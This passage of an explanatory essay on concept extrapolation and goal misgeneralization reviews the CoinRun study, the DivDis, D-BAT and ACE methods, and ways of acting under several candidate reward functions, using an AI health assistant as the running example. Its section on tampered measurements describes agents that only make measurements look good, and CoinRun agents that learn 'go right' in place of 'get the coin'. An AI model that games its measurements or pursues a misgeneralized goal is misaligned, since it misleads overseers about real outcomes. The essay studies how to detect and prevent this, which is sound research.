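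But the assistant could separate countless features besides readings and energy, such as blood pressure in the left arm and blood pressure in the right. Armstrong answers that new data show which distinctions matter. If the two pressures always match, the assistant doesn't need to ask about them. The system doesn't need labels for the new cases, but it has to be able to detect the difference. An assistant with only its four original readings would miss the exhaustion unless the person mentioned it.

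### Tests of concept extrapolation

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried the idea on a platform game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere. Their program used 50 of the test levels, without receiving any reward, to produce two candidate reward functions, one for each goal. A person could then pick the right one by choosing between two pictures.

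| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Pursues the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| Pursues the candidate a person chose | 71.7% |

Hedging between the candidates, before anyone answered a question, produced about half of the improvement over ordinary training, and the answer produced about as much again. Some of either gain may come from further practice on the new levels, which the ordinary agent didn't get. The best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, although the paper's subtitle describes the work as solving this kind of failure. Without a comparison agent trained on the true reward, it is hard to say how many of those misses were just poor play.

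Generating the candidates has turned out to be the harder part. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) introduced DivDis, which trains several classifiers to agree on the labelled examples while making statistically independent predictions on new ones, then uses a few labels to choose between them. A related method, D-BAT, trains its classifiers to disagree on every new example.

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that each diversification method works best when the real concepts disagree as often as the method is designed for. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when they changed the unlabelled examples, and by up to 20 when they replaced the best model and pretraining with the second-best. Looking for more than two hypotheses brought no meaningful improvement.

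Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, address the first of these problems. They start with two classifiers that both fit the labelled data, find the new examples on which the two already disagree most, and train them to disagree more confidently on only those examples. If the assistant has 200 new weeks and expects the two meanings of "healthy" to differ in at least a tenth of them, it would apply this training to 20 weeks. D-BAT would force the classifiers to disagree on all 200, including weeks when the person was plainly ill by any standard.

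This method worked better than DivDis and D-BAT across six image and text datasets when the assumed minimum was correct and close to the true rate, but it worked poorly when the true rate was below that minimum. Daniels and colleagues can estimate the minimum from the data, but they call their estimation rule somewhat ad hoc.

Their test on tampered measurements is the closest to the case of the exhausted patient. The system has to tell good outcomes from cases in which an agent has only made the measurements look good. The method did not use the untrusted measurements, yet on one dataset it came within one percentage point of the best existing detector on a standard accuracy score. On the other, it clearly beat the baselines but not that detector. However, they warn that two classifiers can also learn to disagree about something irrelevant. For example, an assistant might present two meanings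 of "healthy" that differ only in what day of the week it is. A person would notice that in a short question, but might miss a subtler difference.

### Acting while several meanings remain

The assistant will often have to recommend something before it knows which extension is right. Suppose it scores the tablet and the evening walk from 0 to 10 under two possible extensions.

| | Readings | Energy | Average | Sum of logarithms | Lowest score | Largest regret |
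|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 1 | 4 |
| Walk | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.2 | 5 | 5 |

Averaging the scores, as the cautious CoinRun agent did, favours the tablet, because excellent readings make up for misery. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong suggests taking the logarithm of each score before adding them. Every extension then has diminishing returns, and a score near zero sharply lowers the total, so the walk wins. The walk also wins if we choose the option whose lowest score is highest.

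Regret favours the tablet again, because the tablet scores at most 4 points below the best option and the walk up to 5. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives a good reason to use regret in training. If a person has normal readings but is exhausted in one training case in a thousand, a policy that ignores exhaustion and loses 4 points in that case loses only 0.004 on average, so ordinary training does little to correct it. Training to minimise the largest expected regret uses the full 4-point loss, and the paper proves that this protects against learning the wrong goal. But it needs some training cases in which the true reward reflects the difference between normal readings and not being exhausted, and the assistant has none until it asks.

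The sum of logarithms depends on where the scale starts. If every score in the table were 20 points higher, the differences would be the same, but the tablet would narrowly have the highest sum. Somebody therefore has to decide which outcomes are bad enough to score near zero. The time trade-off has a natural zero, being dead, but some states score below it and have no logarithm. It would be simpler to ask the person what they would find unbearable and exclude any option that scores below, say, 2 under any extension, which would rule out the tablet.

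Such a rule can also reject every option. If the person's blood pressure were dangerously high, the readings extension would rate going without the tablet as terrible, while the energy extension would rate taking it as terrible. Adding more extensions makes this more likely. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, gave the extreme example of someone who wants a high bank balance until an arbitrary date and a low one afterwards. No compromise satisfies both this interpretation and the ordinary one. Armstrong would ignore such reversals unless something in the person's behaviour or preferences suggested one. He calls the cautious combination "more a placeholder than a full method".

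When the extensions all lead to the same decision, as they may about tonight's walk, the assistant can act without settling what "healthy" means. When they lead to different decisions, or when no option is tolerable under all of them, it should ask about that particular choice and involve a doctor if the person's safety is at stake. It should ask again after the person has lived with the result for a month, since someone who said they could put up with being tired may have been guessing.
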